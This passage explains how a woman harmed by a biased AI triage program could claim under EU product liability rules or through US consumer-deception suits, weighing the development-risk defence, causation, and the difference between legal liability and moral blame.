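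If the hospital were in the EU and the program fell under the new rules, the woman with the heart attack could claim against the company that made the program. The company might argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive allows this defence unless a member state has excluded it, but the published research on women's symptoms would make it hard to uphold. A claim against the hospital would depend on national law, and in many countries she would have to prove negligence.

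Whether she can prove causation can also depend on whom she sues. In the company's test, the program wrongly told 25 women to wait, and the nurses had also told 20 of them to wait. The hospital could therefore argue that she would probably have had to wait even without the program. That argument would help the manufacturer less, because the relevant comparison would be with a program without the defect.

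The directive can make a careful company pay for a defect it did not know about, which is defensible because the company profits from the product and can insure itself. Paying does not imply moral guilt. The nurses who dismissed women's symptoms out of prejudice may deserve blame, but the woman would have no claim against them under the directive because they did not make the product.

A company can also be liable for what it says about its product. In the United States, state attorneys general can sue companies that deceive consumers. If the makers of the triage program had advertised it as equally reliable for men and women without checking, the court in such a suit would consider whether the evidence supported the advertisement. It would not need to decide whether the program understood anything about heart attacks, or whether any employee deserved moral blame.
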